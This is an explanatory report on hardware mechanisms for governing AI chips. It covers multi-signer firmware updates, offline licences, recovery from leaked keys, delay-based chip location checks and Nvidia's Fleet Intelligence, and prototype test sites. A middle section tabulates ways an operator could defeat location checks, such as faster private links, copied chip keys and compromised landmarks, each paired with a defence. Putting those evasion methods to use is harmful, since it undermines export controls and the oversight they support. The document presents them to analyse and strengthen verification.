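Even security components that experts designed in the open contain flaws. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search the code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, which provides firmware for the security chips in servers. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs.

Because of an earlier bug, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had permission to give them. An attacker could use this to disrupt the chip or gain direct access to its memory. A governance scheme would rely on this kind of component to confirm that the meter can be trusted.

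The 64 bugs include missing second lines of defence, and MacDonald and colleagues did not attack any chips in use, so not all of the bugs are proven ways to break in. But the search probably missed many others. Even with the best AI model they tried, it found only 17 of 34 bugs that the maintainers already knew about. Engineers can patch most firmware, but they cannot change the start-up code or the circuits once the chip leaves the factory. The permanent part should therefore be as small as possible, and everything else should be replaceable.

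Rules will need replacing too, for example when better algorithms make an old compute threshold too high. But anyone who can replace the firmware can also make the meter undercount, copy customers' data or stop the chips. Checking signatures can't distinguish a bug fix from a back door if both are validly signed.

### Three signatures out of five

FlexHEG's main answer is the *k*-of-*n* approval mentioned earlier. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for the check, in which the chip ignores signatures from unknown parties, counts each approver only once and accepts the update when it has *k* valid signatures. A change to the whole system could require more signatures than a small adjustment to a threshold.

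Suppose there are five signers. Each is unavailable 5% of the time and has a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that a thief has its key or that it is colluding with others. If these events are independent, the chance that exactly *j* signers are unavailable is C(5, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(5−*j*), where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* signers from five. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 and 0.95 with 0.99 gives the chance that exactly *j* are compromised.

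| Signatures required | Chance that a good update is blocked | Chance that enough signers are compromised to pass a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | About 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring three of five signatures looks like a good compromise only if the signers fail independently, which is doubtful. All five might store their keys in the same brand of security module. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in that module exposes every key, the risk of a bad update is about 100 times the figure in the table. Using different equipment, software and staff would reduce this risk. The signers may also all rely on the same few reviewers, in which case five signatures would provide little more assurance than one.

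Politics links the key holders more strongly. Three allied states might decide together to sign a rule that harms the other two, without anyone stealing a key. States also withhold signatures on purpose, so a 5% chance of being unavailable is a poor guide to how often one would refuse.

### When signers disagree

*International Security Applications* describes how a majority could write a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. Each update would then need every signature, so more updates would be blocked.

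A blocked update is most serious if firmware expires. Under the basic flexHEG scheme, each version might last three months, after which the chip locks until it receives a new one. This keeps every operator on the current rules, but it also lets one state threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. That threat would be especially tempting for a state that had found a way to keep its own chips running.

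The study's remedy is to let a smaller group, perhaps a majority, extend the current version. But if the states agree on a stricter rule and one of them can extend the old version alone, that state could sign an extension in secret and keep using the old rule in a hidden data centre. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but gives a small group more power to block extensions. Another possibility is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves the details of this device to further research.

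#### May the owner refuse?

If the chips only prove claims, the owner can safely decline an update, because each report identifies the version that produced it and the verifier can decide whether to accept an old one. Updates can't be optional for chips that enforce rules, because an owner would decline any update that made the rules stricter.

*International Security Applications* uses a simple model to compare the stability of the two arrangements. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two rival states, and winning an AI race is worth *U*. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *w*. A state gains by breaking the agreement only if *U*(1 − *c*)*w* is greater than 1. With *U* at 1.5 and *c* at 10%, *w* would have to exceed 74%.

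The rival can respond to a detected breach immediately when chips only report, which keeps *w* near 50%, but if chips enforce rules, the rival's chips may still be locked, so the first state to break the agreement could gain a bigger lead. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed values. Raising *U* to 2, for example, lowers the break-even point to 56%. Still, the model is a reason to prefer voluntary updates wherever verification alone would be enough.

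#### Limits on the signers

Dalrymple wants a guarantee that no future update could let an authority read or alter the owner's data. He would also require public rules, so that nobody could shut down a chip with a secret command. Open code helps the owner check for such a command before installing an update.

Dalrymple would also let an update permanently rule out certain kinds of future rule. Such a ban is hard to put into code, because a program can't easily recognise a rule that "disadvantages a particular state". A simpler protection is a permanent fallback that always allows small computations, but early flexHEG devices may not be able to support one. Petrie and Aarne add that if the fallback had a flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

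### Licences that run out

Offline licensing enforces both expiry and updates. The chip works only while it has a valid licence, and the operator can deliver that licence by any route, including on a storage device. In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks four things before accepting it:

- The regulator's signature is valid.
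- The licence names this particular chip.
- The licence number is higher than any the chip has already used.
- The allowance is a reasonable number.

His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use this up in just under a week.

The chip has to keep track of which licences it has used, or the operator could load the same one again. Petrie suggests recording them in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. With 100 fuses, a chip used for five years could accept one licence every 18 days. The chip could instead send the regulator a new random number (a challenge) each time it needs a licence, as the security blocks in Petrie's later design do.

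Fresh challenges have to leave the data centre, which conflicts with Dalrymple's requirement that the system work where data can enter but not leave. The amount of outgoing data depends on the design. If 100,000 chips each had 1,000 of Petrie's security blocks, one round of licensing would send out 1.6 gigabytes of random numbers. Encrypted data also looks random, so somebody could hide stolen data among the challenges.

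A licence with an expiry date needs a clock that the operator can't stop or turn back, so the clock has to be inside the tamper protection and have its own power. A licence could instead run out after a set number of cycles, but the operator could then leave chips idle and save the allowance for a time when the regulator has stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving proof that the chip has used its old ones.

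A licence can also state the oldest firmware version it will work with, which forces the operator to update before using the licence. The licence's length determines how long an operator can ignore a new rule. The 10^26 FLOP run described earlier takes 29 days, so a three-month licence would leave time for three such runs under the old rule. Daily licences would cut the delay to a day, but a short breakdown at the licensing office could stop every chip. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup.

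### Recovering from failures

#### A leaked root key

Carmakers limit the damage from a leaked key by using layers of keys. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a root key that authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. If an intermediate key leaks, the manufacturer can use the root key to authorise a replacement, and the cars must then reject the old one. If the root key leaks, the thief can authorise new keys too. An AI chip would therefore need a second root key that could cancel the first. This second key would be installed at the factory and stored separately from the first.

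The public key in Petrie's embedded off-switch cannot be replaced, because it is part of the circuit. A thief with the matching private key could issue licences for the rest of the chips' lives. If every copy of the private key were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping several backups and using a different key for each batch of chips. With ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips.

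If the manufacturer's certifying key leaked, a verifier could use a register of the chips' public keys, trusting those registered before the leak and rejecting any added later. This works only if the verifier knows when the leak happened. If several parties held copies of the register, whoever stole the key could not add entries unnoticed.

#### A lost signer

If one of five signers permanently loses its key, a rule requiring all five signatures blocks every later update, including one to replace the lost key. A three-of-five rule would still work, but the chance that an update is blocked would rise from 0.12% to 1.4%. The remaining signers should therefore replace the lost key quickly, using an update that changes the list of approvers, and the scheme has to allow such updates from the start.

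#### A faulty update to a million chips

OpenTitan keeps two copies of the firmware. According to OpenTitan's draft procedure for changing keys and settings, the owner installs the new version beside the old one and restarts the chip. If the chip finds no valid new firmware, it starts the old version. The owner confirms the change only after the new version has started successfully. A governance chip would also have to wait for the new version to start successfully before raising the minimum version it accepts, or it would reject the old version kept as a backup.

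Two copies don't help with a fault that appears later, such as a counter that fails after a week. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few chips first. If a fault affects one chip in 1,000, a random trial on 3,000 of a million chips has a 95% chance of revealing it, while the rest keep running the old version. Rival states would have to take part equally in the trial. Otherwise, a state that updated last could use the old, weaker rule after everyone else had given it up.

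#### Resale across a border

The owner of an OpenTitan chip can unlock it for any buyer, or only for a named one, without the manufacturer's help. The buyer then installs its own keys, and the chip gets a new owner identity. The chip also keeps its original identity, which OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes as created during manufacture. Having these two separate identities would suit chip governance, because a buyer needs to control its own software but shouldn't be able to erase a chip's history by selling the chip to itself.

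A governed chip would also need a third set of keys to control its rules, so that neither buyer nor seller could change them. If the chip moved to another country, the licensing authority might have to change. The old and new regulators could both sign the transfer, but they would need an agreed procedure for a sale that one of them opposed. If the old regulator's key is built into the circuit, that regulator can block the chip for as long as the chip needs licences from it.

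### Proofs, negotiations and drills

Mathematicians can settle part of this without any hardware. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. The signature check is short enough to be a good candidate for a mathematical proof that it has no such bugs. Researchers could also search a model of the whole update process for sequences of events that leave two conflicting versions valid or lock every chip. However, a proof covers only what its specification states, so it could have caught the Caliptra bug only if the specification had said which callers could give which commands.

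Nobody can prove who ought to hold the keys, so states would have to negotiate how many signers there are, who has a veto, who may extend an old version, and what happens when a signer refuses. They could test a draft agreement in a negotiation exercise where one team tries to gain an advantage by withholding its signature.

Engineers can rehearse much of the rest on existing chips. Petrie estimates that a basic version of offline licensing for an AI chip would take three months to develop, but only the manufacturer can sign firmware for such a chip, so OpenTitan devices would be easier to start with. Five organisations in different countries could each hold a key and together issue an update every month for a year. The organisers could declare one key stolen without warning, take another signer offline and send a deliberately broken update. They would learn how long recovery takes and how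 many chips need repair by hand. The year would also produce 60 signature requests, enough for a rough check on the 5% figure, though volunteers in a drill have much less reason to refuse than rival states.

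## How did chip location checks get from paper into use?

Location checks reached real data centres because Nvidia's newer chips already had the signing keys the checks needed, and because Congress was moving towards requiring such checks. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that some cloud providers outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, software that reports which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs by Nvidia's count. But Nvidia's public documentation doesn't describe the method researchers had proposed, which uses a chip's response time to work out how far away it is.

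### Distance from a delay

In delay-based location, a server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. In general, the distance is at most ½*tv*, where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's speed.

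The true distance is usually much shorter than the bound, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep only the fastest reply.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, where there is a landmark. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan. A second landmark would narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of both. O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways of combining these distance bounds.

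The signature shows that this particular chip replied, and not some other computer in Singapore. The verifier therefore needs a trustworthy record of which public key belongs to which chip. It doesn't need workload classification or metering, because the rule concerns only where the chip is, and the delay gives the same kind of evidence whether the chip is training a model, serving customers or idle.

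The accuracy of a location check depends mostly on how close the landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports measured bounds of 79 km for a rented B200 near many landmarks and 298 km for a rented V100 whose nearest reliable landmark was further away. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the limit at about 20 miles (32 km), according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in one city. A chip's location also doesn't show who is renting it from abroad.

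### How an operator could cheat

An operator can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves almost nothing. So it matters who the rule requires to prove the chip's location. An operator that has to prove a chip is in Malaysia only fails the check by adding delay, but if the verifier has to prove that the chip is in China, the operator can add delay and never be caught.

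*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses several other ways to get around the check. The table lists one more, which is stealing a chip's key.

| What the operator does | Effect on the check | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a faster line than the verifier allowed for | The chip seems nearer than it is | Assume the fastest possible signal, and put landmarks close to the chips |
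| Copies the chip's key to a computer near the landmark | The computer answers for a chip that is elsewhere | Tamper protection, or a way to recognise the chip without its key |
| Takes control of a landmark | The landmark reports false times | Compare landmarks run by different parties |
| Keeps the chip offline | No reply arrives | A register of chips, and inspections when one stops answering |

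A faster line can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds. A private cable can take a more direct route, and a radio link can carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second. At that speed, a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request could come from a chip 1,500 km away. A cautious verifier would assume this higher speed and accept a larger maximum distance.

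Copying the key is more serious because it defeats the check at any distance. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

The last row of the table matters most for smuggling, which often happens in transit. A chip in a crate can't respond to a location check, so the check can show only that the chip never reported from its approved address. Somebody then has to go and look.

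Location checks have one clear advantage over a visit in that they can detect replicas. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro took part in a scheme that showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. Such a replica would fail a location check because it can't sign a random number.

### From a proposal to a requirement

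The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips* in April 2024. It compared ways of locating chips and judged delay-based checks the most promising. It estimated that costs would be low, at less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmarks.

A later demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's commercial cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (September 2025). This suggests that a verifier could rent landmark servers instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary.

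Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The aim was to stop buyers abroad from diverting advanced chips to countries such as China. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its definition of a chip security mechanism, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), includes periodic on-site audits or inventories. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to choose what to require, using techniques feasible at the time. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an operator could prepare for each visit. The Congressional Budget Office estimates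 in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that carrying out this version would cost $12 million through 2031.

Nvidia separately announced an optional service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs in December 2025, and made the service, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026. The November 2026 requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, which will use the service to show the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, audits them. Nvidia also plans to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

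Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or total number of chips sold, and that no outsider has checked the figure of 100,000 chips. That many would fill a single very large cluster. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing.

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Bloomberg's Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet released or voted on the bill's final text. Eastland describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it may not make delay-based checks compulsory even if it passes.

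### Does Fleet Intelligence measure delay?

The public evidence conflicts. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia's software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which relayed the report, says the estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Nvidia had demonstrated the feature only in private. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says the tool uses delay, but doesn't explain how.

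Nvidia's own technical pages describe a simpler system. According to its post on the May 2026 release, the customer installs a small program on each server. The program reads the chips' telemetry and passes on signed evidence of their identity and firmware, which a separate Nvidia service checks daily or on request. The post doesn't mention timing a chip's replies to locate it.

Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones" by place, such as a data centre or country. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the operator enters the zone when installing the program, so a zone entered this way is the operator's own claim. The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list no delay-based location feature. They mention a location field, but not how the software fills it in.

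Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The location in a signed report can still be wrong if the operator supplied it.

Nvidia may use delay measurements that it hasn't documented, or may add them for the audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said how it will verify locations. Until it does, only a signed inventory with a location attached has been shown to have reached large fleets. About three months before the new requirement, Avellar and Grunewald still listed delay-based location among the mechanisms not yet used to verify export controls.

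Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s and H200s, but it supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The inventory of 100,000 GPUs may therefore include many whose identity the tool can't confirm with a signature.

No published test shows how well Fleet Intelligence works against an operator who tries to deceive it. The research on rented chips doesn't fill this gap, because its guarantees apply only when the host cooperates. Ansari therefore seems right that tamper-resistant location checks still need research.

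### Were the requirements untested and infeasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill. In July 2025, it and other industry groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before legislating. In March 2026, it called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to an MIT Technology Review article relayed by Infobae.

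Supporters replied that the method was old and the hardware already in place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that companies have used delay-based location commercially for years, with a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie argues from his experience as an Intel firmware engineer that the update would take Nvidia little work. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, but never in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

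In September 2026, CSET concluded that having chips report their position by signal was the cheapest option under the bill, according to Infobae's account of the same article. Infobae also describes that option as the hardest to evade.

These replies largely answer the objection that location checks are infeasible. The physics is settled, the chips can sign messages, and someone has made a basic version work on an H100. The objection that the checks are untested still stands in the case that matters most, where an opponent is determined to defeat them. Commercial users of internet geolocation rarely face anyone who would take a chip apart to copy its key, or lease a private cable to make the chip seem closer.

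Opponents also worried about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could make the chips easier to attack. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that delay-based checks need no hidden access and that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. This reply addresses deliberate back doors but not bugs, so the feature should do as little as possible beyond signing a number and returning it.

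A fairly cheap trial could settle most of the remaining questions. Researchers could place chips in several cities and let a red team secretly move some of them, use faster network connections and hand over copied keys. The trial would measure how often moved chips passed the location check and how often chips still at their reported location failed it.

### What moved location checks forward

The proposal was credible because the science was simple and anyone could check the arithmetic, and it was cheap to implement because the hardware already existed. Both advantages were present in April 2024, but neither led to a product for the next year and a half. The H100 demonstration helped supporters argue that the method worked, yet the industry association still called it untested months later.

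Operators probably installed Fleet Intelligence on many of the machines for commercial reasons unrelated to export controls. The software helps them find overheating, faulty and idle chips. Nvidia could therefore later make an existing product compulsory instead of designing one for regulators.

Political pressure best explains why the tool became compulsory when it did. Nvidia announced the requirement in the same week as congressional hearings on how its chips had reached China, while lawmakers were deciding whether to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. The release notes show no new way of locating chips that would explain the timing. Nvidia says it acted to fight smuggling, and it might have required the tool without the pressure, but it had left the tool optional for almost a year.

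### Would the same route work for harder mechanisms?

Location checks took 31 months to go from the April 2024 proposal to Nvidia's requirement. That is much faster than Ansari's timetable for on-chip mechanisms, because software can add the checks to chips that customers already own. Software can't add a tamper-proof operation counter to a chip that lacks the protected circuits, no matter how much Congress pushes for one.

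Licences are the mechanism most likely to move from paper into use next. Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. Petrie has argued that recent chips may already have the parts for this. But owners would have far more reason to break a licence check than a location check, because an expired licence stops a chip that may have cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a location check only reports a problem. The experience with Fleet Intelligence is little help in predicting how well licences would resist tampering, because nobody has shown how that tool performs against an owner who wants to defeat it.

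## What does building a prototype settle that a paper cannot?

A prototype can show how much a mechanism slows real work, whether its parts still function when combined, and how long an attacker takes to bypass it. It can't show which rule governments will want to check, or how hard operators will try to cheat. People who want to build early and people who want more study first disagree mainly about which of these unknowns matters most. They can also mean very different things by "building", from writing a program that runs on a rented GPU to manufacturing a new chip, which costs tens of millions of dollars.

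### The case for building early

Engineers can calculate how much rare delays in guarantee processors would slow a cluster, but they have to time a real device to find out how often those delays happen. The average time to handle a message, which a designer can estimate, doesn't determine how fast a cluster trains, because the chips wait for one another at every step and the slowest message holds up all of them. Suppose each processor delays one step in 100,000. On a server with eight chips, about 0.008% of steps would be delayed. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the chance that at least one chip holds up a given step is 1 − (1 − 10^−5)^100,000, or 63%.

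Overhead also affects security, because makers remove protections that slow their products down. Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment for ordinary processors, once detected attempts to replace the contents of memory with an older copy. According to *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research company Flashbots, Intel removed that protection because it reduced performance. If designers of governance hardware discover such a slowdown late, they may have to drop a protection that the verifier was relying on.

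Other problems arise only when parts have to work together. Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full flexHEG system, and a design could meet each one separately but not all at once. They have already found one conflict between features. The guarantee processor would ideally read the AI chip's memory directly, which Nvidia lets outside devices do, but Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks such reads. An operator couldn't use both unless Nvidia changed something. Petrie and Aarne found this conflict on paper, but nobody can find conflicts that way between features a manufacturer hasn't documented.

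A red team with a real server can also attack whatever the designers left out of their diagrams. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned trial whose targets include the debugging port and the memory chip that holds a server's start-up code. Reviewers of a paper design can name such weak points, but they can't measure how long it takes to exploit them.

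The last argument for an early start is that hardware takes years to spread. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that governments need not use the features as soon as chips have them, and that installing them early would keep the option open for a crisis. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) adds that research and development now could make later agreements more likely by reducing the costs and security worries of verification.

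### The case for studying first

Builders have to assume some kind of attacker, and that assumption can remain in the product after its use changes. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX to protect copyrighted material on single-user desktop computers. Cloud companies then began considering it for servers that many customers share, which exposed it to attackers its designers had not planned for.

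*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* explains such failures differently, arguing that engineers have long known how to stop many of the attacks, but chipmakers left the defences out because few customers demanded high security. On that view, stronger customer demand might have made SGX safer, but further study would not have. For governance hardware, that demand would have to come from a regulator or a group of states, and they can't specify what they need until they have decided whom they want to stop. The threat model is therefore worth settling before a manufacturer fixes its design, though not necessarily before a researcher builds a test device.

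Builders could also produce something that works but nobody needs. An accurate meter for training compute would be little use to states that had agreed to limit inference. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, describes the choice between flexible mechanisms, which could check many kinds of activity, and narrow ones, which might be technically easier. Builders are unsure which claims to verify. Lucid invites AI companies, governments and security researchers to suggest claims for it to test. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes a similar request and explains that some verification tools work for several rules while others work for only one.

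This uncertainty is a reason to talk to governments before choosing a design. But officials may not know what to ask for until they see what is possible, so builders who wait for requirements could wait indefinitely. A cheap demonstration could start the conversation, as long as its builders are willing to discard it.

Early hardware can become permanent before the institutions it depends on exist. Small security chips called Trusted Platform Modules spread to millions of office computers from 2006, when Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption began to support them. These chips can report which software a computer has started, but a verifier needs a list of correct values to compare the report with. According to Unmitigated Risk, the infrastructure for supplying those values never appeared. An AI chip with a perfect signing key would have the same problem without a trustworthy register of keys.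 DARPA's *AISS*, a page about the agency's programme to automate secure chip design, warns that adding security to a finished chip is "nearly impossible". This is a reason to build security in early, but it also makes an early mistake much harder to fix.

*Fides*, a small open-source program, illustrates the danger of false confidence. It simulates an operator who hides a training step among inference jobs. The operator commits to a record of its work, and the verifier then checks a random sample. One check has about a 46% chance of catching the cheat, and ten have a 99.8% chance. In one demonstration run, the program caught the cheat on the third check. But the program also generates the traces it inspects, using published descriptions of training and inference. The test therefore shows that the sampling and signatures work, but provides no evidence that real training would look like the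 simulation. The project's documentation states this limitation plainly, but a politician who sees only the demonstration might not read it.

A prototype can mislead people, but more study would not solve this problem, since a persuasive paper can mislead them too. A better safeguard is to have someone other than the builder choose the tests, and to publish the failures.

### Kinds of building

| What engineers build | What it can teach | What it leaves open |
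|---|---|---|
| Software on ordinary GPUs | Whether a method works and how often it errs | Whether an operator could falsify the data it receives |
| Added sensors | Whether outside measurements agree with a chip's own readings | How to protect thousands of sensors from the operator |
| Programmable test chips | Whether the logic is correct and can keep up with real traffic | Heat, speed and tamper resistance in a finished product |
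| Retrofitted servers | Overhead, conflicts between parts, and how long attacks take | Faults that are too rare to appear in a few machines |
| New silicon | Whether the protection fits inside a leading chip, and how hard it is to remove | Whether states would agree to use it |

Software is the easiest part to build first and to change later. Petrie and Aarne estimate that programs for checking basic rules, such as how many chips a job used, would take about four person-years once a reliable record of the work exists. Researchers could develop these programs on any computer.

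Sensors don't have to cost much either. Rahman's classifier relied on telemetry that an operator could forge, so he is planning a rig that also records physical traces of the work. The parts listed on his project page at Manifund, a funding platform, add up to $13,144. Of this, $11,230 is for computing equipment, including six RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards at $900 each. The other $1,914 is for a current probe, a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, the electronics to read them, and a 3D printer.

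A research fellow is assembling the rig. Rahman plans to begin his experiments when all the hardware is running, so the page contains no results. Using consumer cards keeps the price down but limits what the rig can show, because his earlier classifiers, trained on one consumer chip, often failed on data-centre chips. The rig is better suited to finding out which sensors are worth installing in a data centre than to predicting how accurate they would be there.

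Programmable chips (FPGAs) let engineers correct a circuit without manufacturing it again. For the most advanced chips, a set of masks (the templates used to print the circuits) can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to S2C's *Prototypical*. S2C sells equipment for prototyping on FPGAs, so it has an interest in stressing that expense. Petrie and Aarne suggest testing parts of flexHEG on a programmable network card or an FPGA attached to a leading AI chip, and leaving security until later. That is a sensible way to test whether the logic works, but a successful demonstration would provide no evidence that the design resists tampering.

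Retrofitting means adding hardware to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free for a guarantee processor. Using a slot requires less help from Nvidia than changing the chip, and it could reach chips already in use. But an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a part inside it, so the retrofit may need its own enclosure.

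### Two test sites for whole systems

Lucid, a startup that develops location checks and power monitoring for AI chips, plans to retrofit two servers with eight H100s each. They are to sit in a research institute funded by a European government, in a cluster that carries live work. Lucid wants to test whether the operator can prove where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded. Its design has four main parts:

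1. A security board built around an FPGA starts before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware of other components and signs the power readings.
2. Trusted execution environments in the main processor and the AI chips attest to the software and the model.
3. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic record how much data moves, without keeping the contents.
4. A separate computer compares these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs, then issues a signed record of the result.

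If the operator listed a training job as inference, for example, the power readings might contradict the list. An attacker would have to forge several sources consistently, which should be harder than forging one. But more sources also create more ways for readings to conflict even when the operator is honest. If the traffic limiter made the chips pause, for instance, normal work could look suspicious. Only a test of the combined system would show how often that happens.

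The testing arrangement is unusually strong. The host institute will decide how to attack the system, and Lucid won't review the plan in advance. Both must agree on publication rules before testing starts, and negative results will be published along with positive ones. The institute has the same physical access that a real operator would have. With only 16 chips doing live work, though, it may be reluctant to try attacks that destroy hardware.

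Lucid's targets are less demanding than the setup. The system should estimate compute from power to within 10% of H100 benchmarks, and it should detect moved chips and network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid also intends to fix every serious vulnerability found during the tests. The targets include no minimum detection rate for moved chips and no maximum rate of false alarms. Ten detections in ten attempts would be limited evidence of reliability, because a system that detects only 74% of moves would still achieve this one time in 20.

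Rare false alarms are even harder to measure in a small trial. Lucid's project will last 18 months, so its 16 chips would provide at most 24 chip-years of operation. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 0.125 per chip per year, at 95% confidence. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would mean 12,500 false alarms a year, or about 34 a day. The trial could reveal a high rate, but it can't prove that the rate is low enough for a large cluster.

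Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000 chips, and that the system can't detect undeclared chips elsewhere. It also says the result won't be good enough for a treaty. Amodo describes Lucid as already operating the test site, but Lucid's own announcement reports no results and describes a project that is just starting.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of a different approach on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers when a second run doesn't reproduce them exactly. The operator and the checker use the same random seed, so if the operator is honest, the second run should choose nearly the same tokens despite small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on memory wipes, power analysis and the design of the taps. Its announcement, published after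 28 July 2026, includes no completion date or measurements from the pilot.

Amodo has also graded the 17 engineering tasks that taps and recomputation require. *Fides* summarises the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so either at least one number in the summary is wrong or a task appears twice. *Fides* and Lucid's account of the same assessment both list the security of the recomputation servers and the reporting of results as not on track. Lucid's account adds that nobody has started red-teaming the recomputation system.

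The grades are the opinion of one company, which sells services in this field and benefits from a long list of unfinished tasks. Still, the list shows how little software alone can achieve. *Fides* counts six of the 17 tasks as entirely physical, such as installing the taps and guarding the building. Lucid says that the algorithms have progressed well but most of the work needed to deploy them has not.

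### FlexHEG's four projects

Petrie and Aarne's plan for flexHEG is a useful guide to what a larger effort would involve. They propose four projects with a combined budget of $10 million to $100 million:

| Project | Result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | A tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network cards, then an open-source processor design | 2–4 for the review, 10–40 for the design |
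| Record of the work | A language for describing what the chips compute, with checks and translation tools | About 24 |
| Automatic checks | Programs that decide from the record whether the operator kept a rule | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

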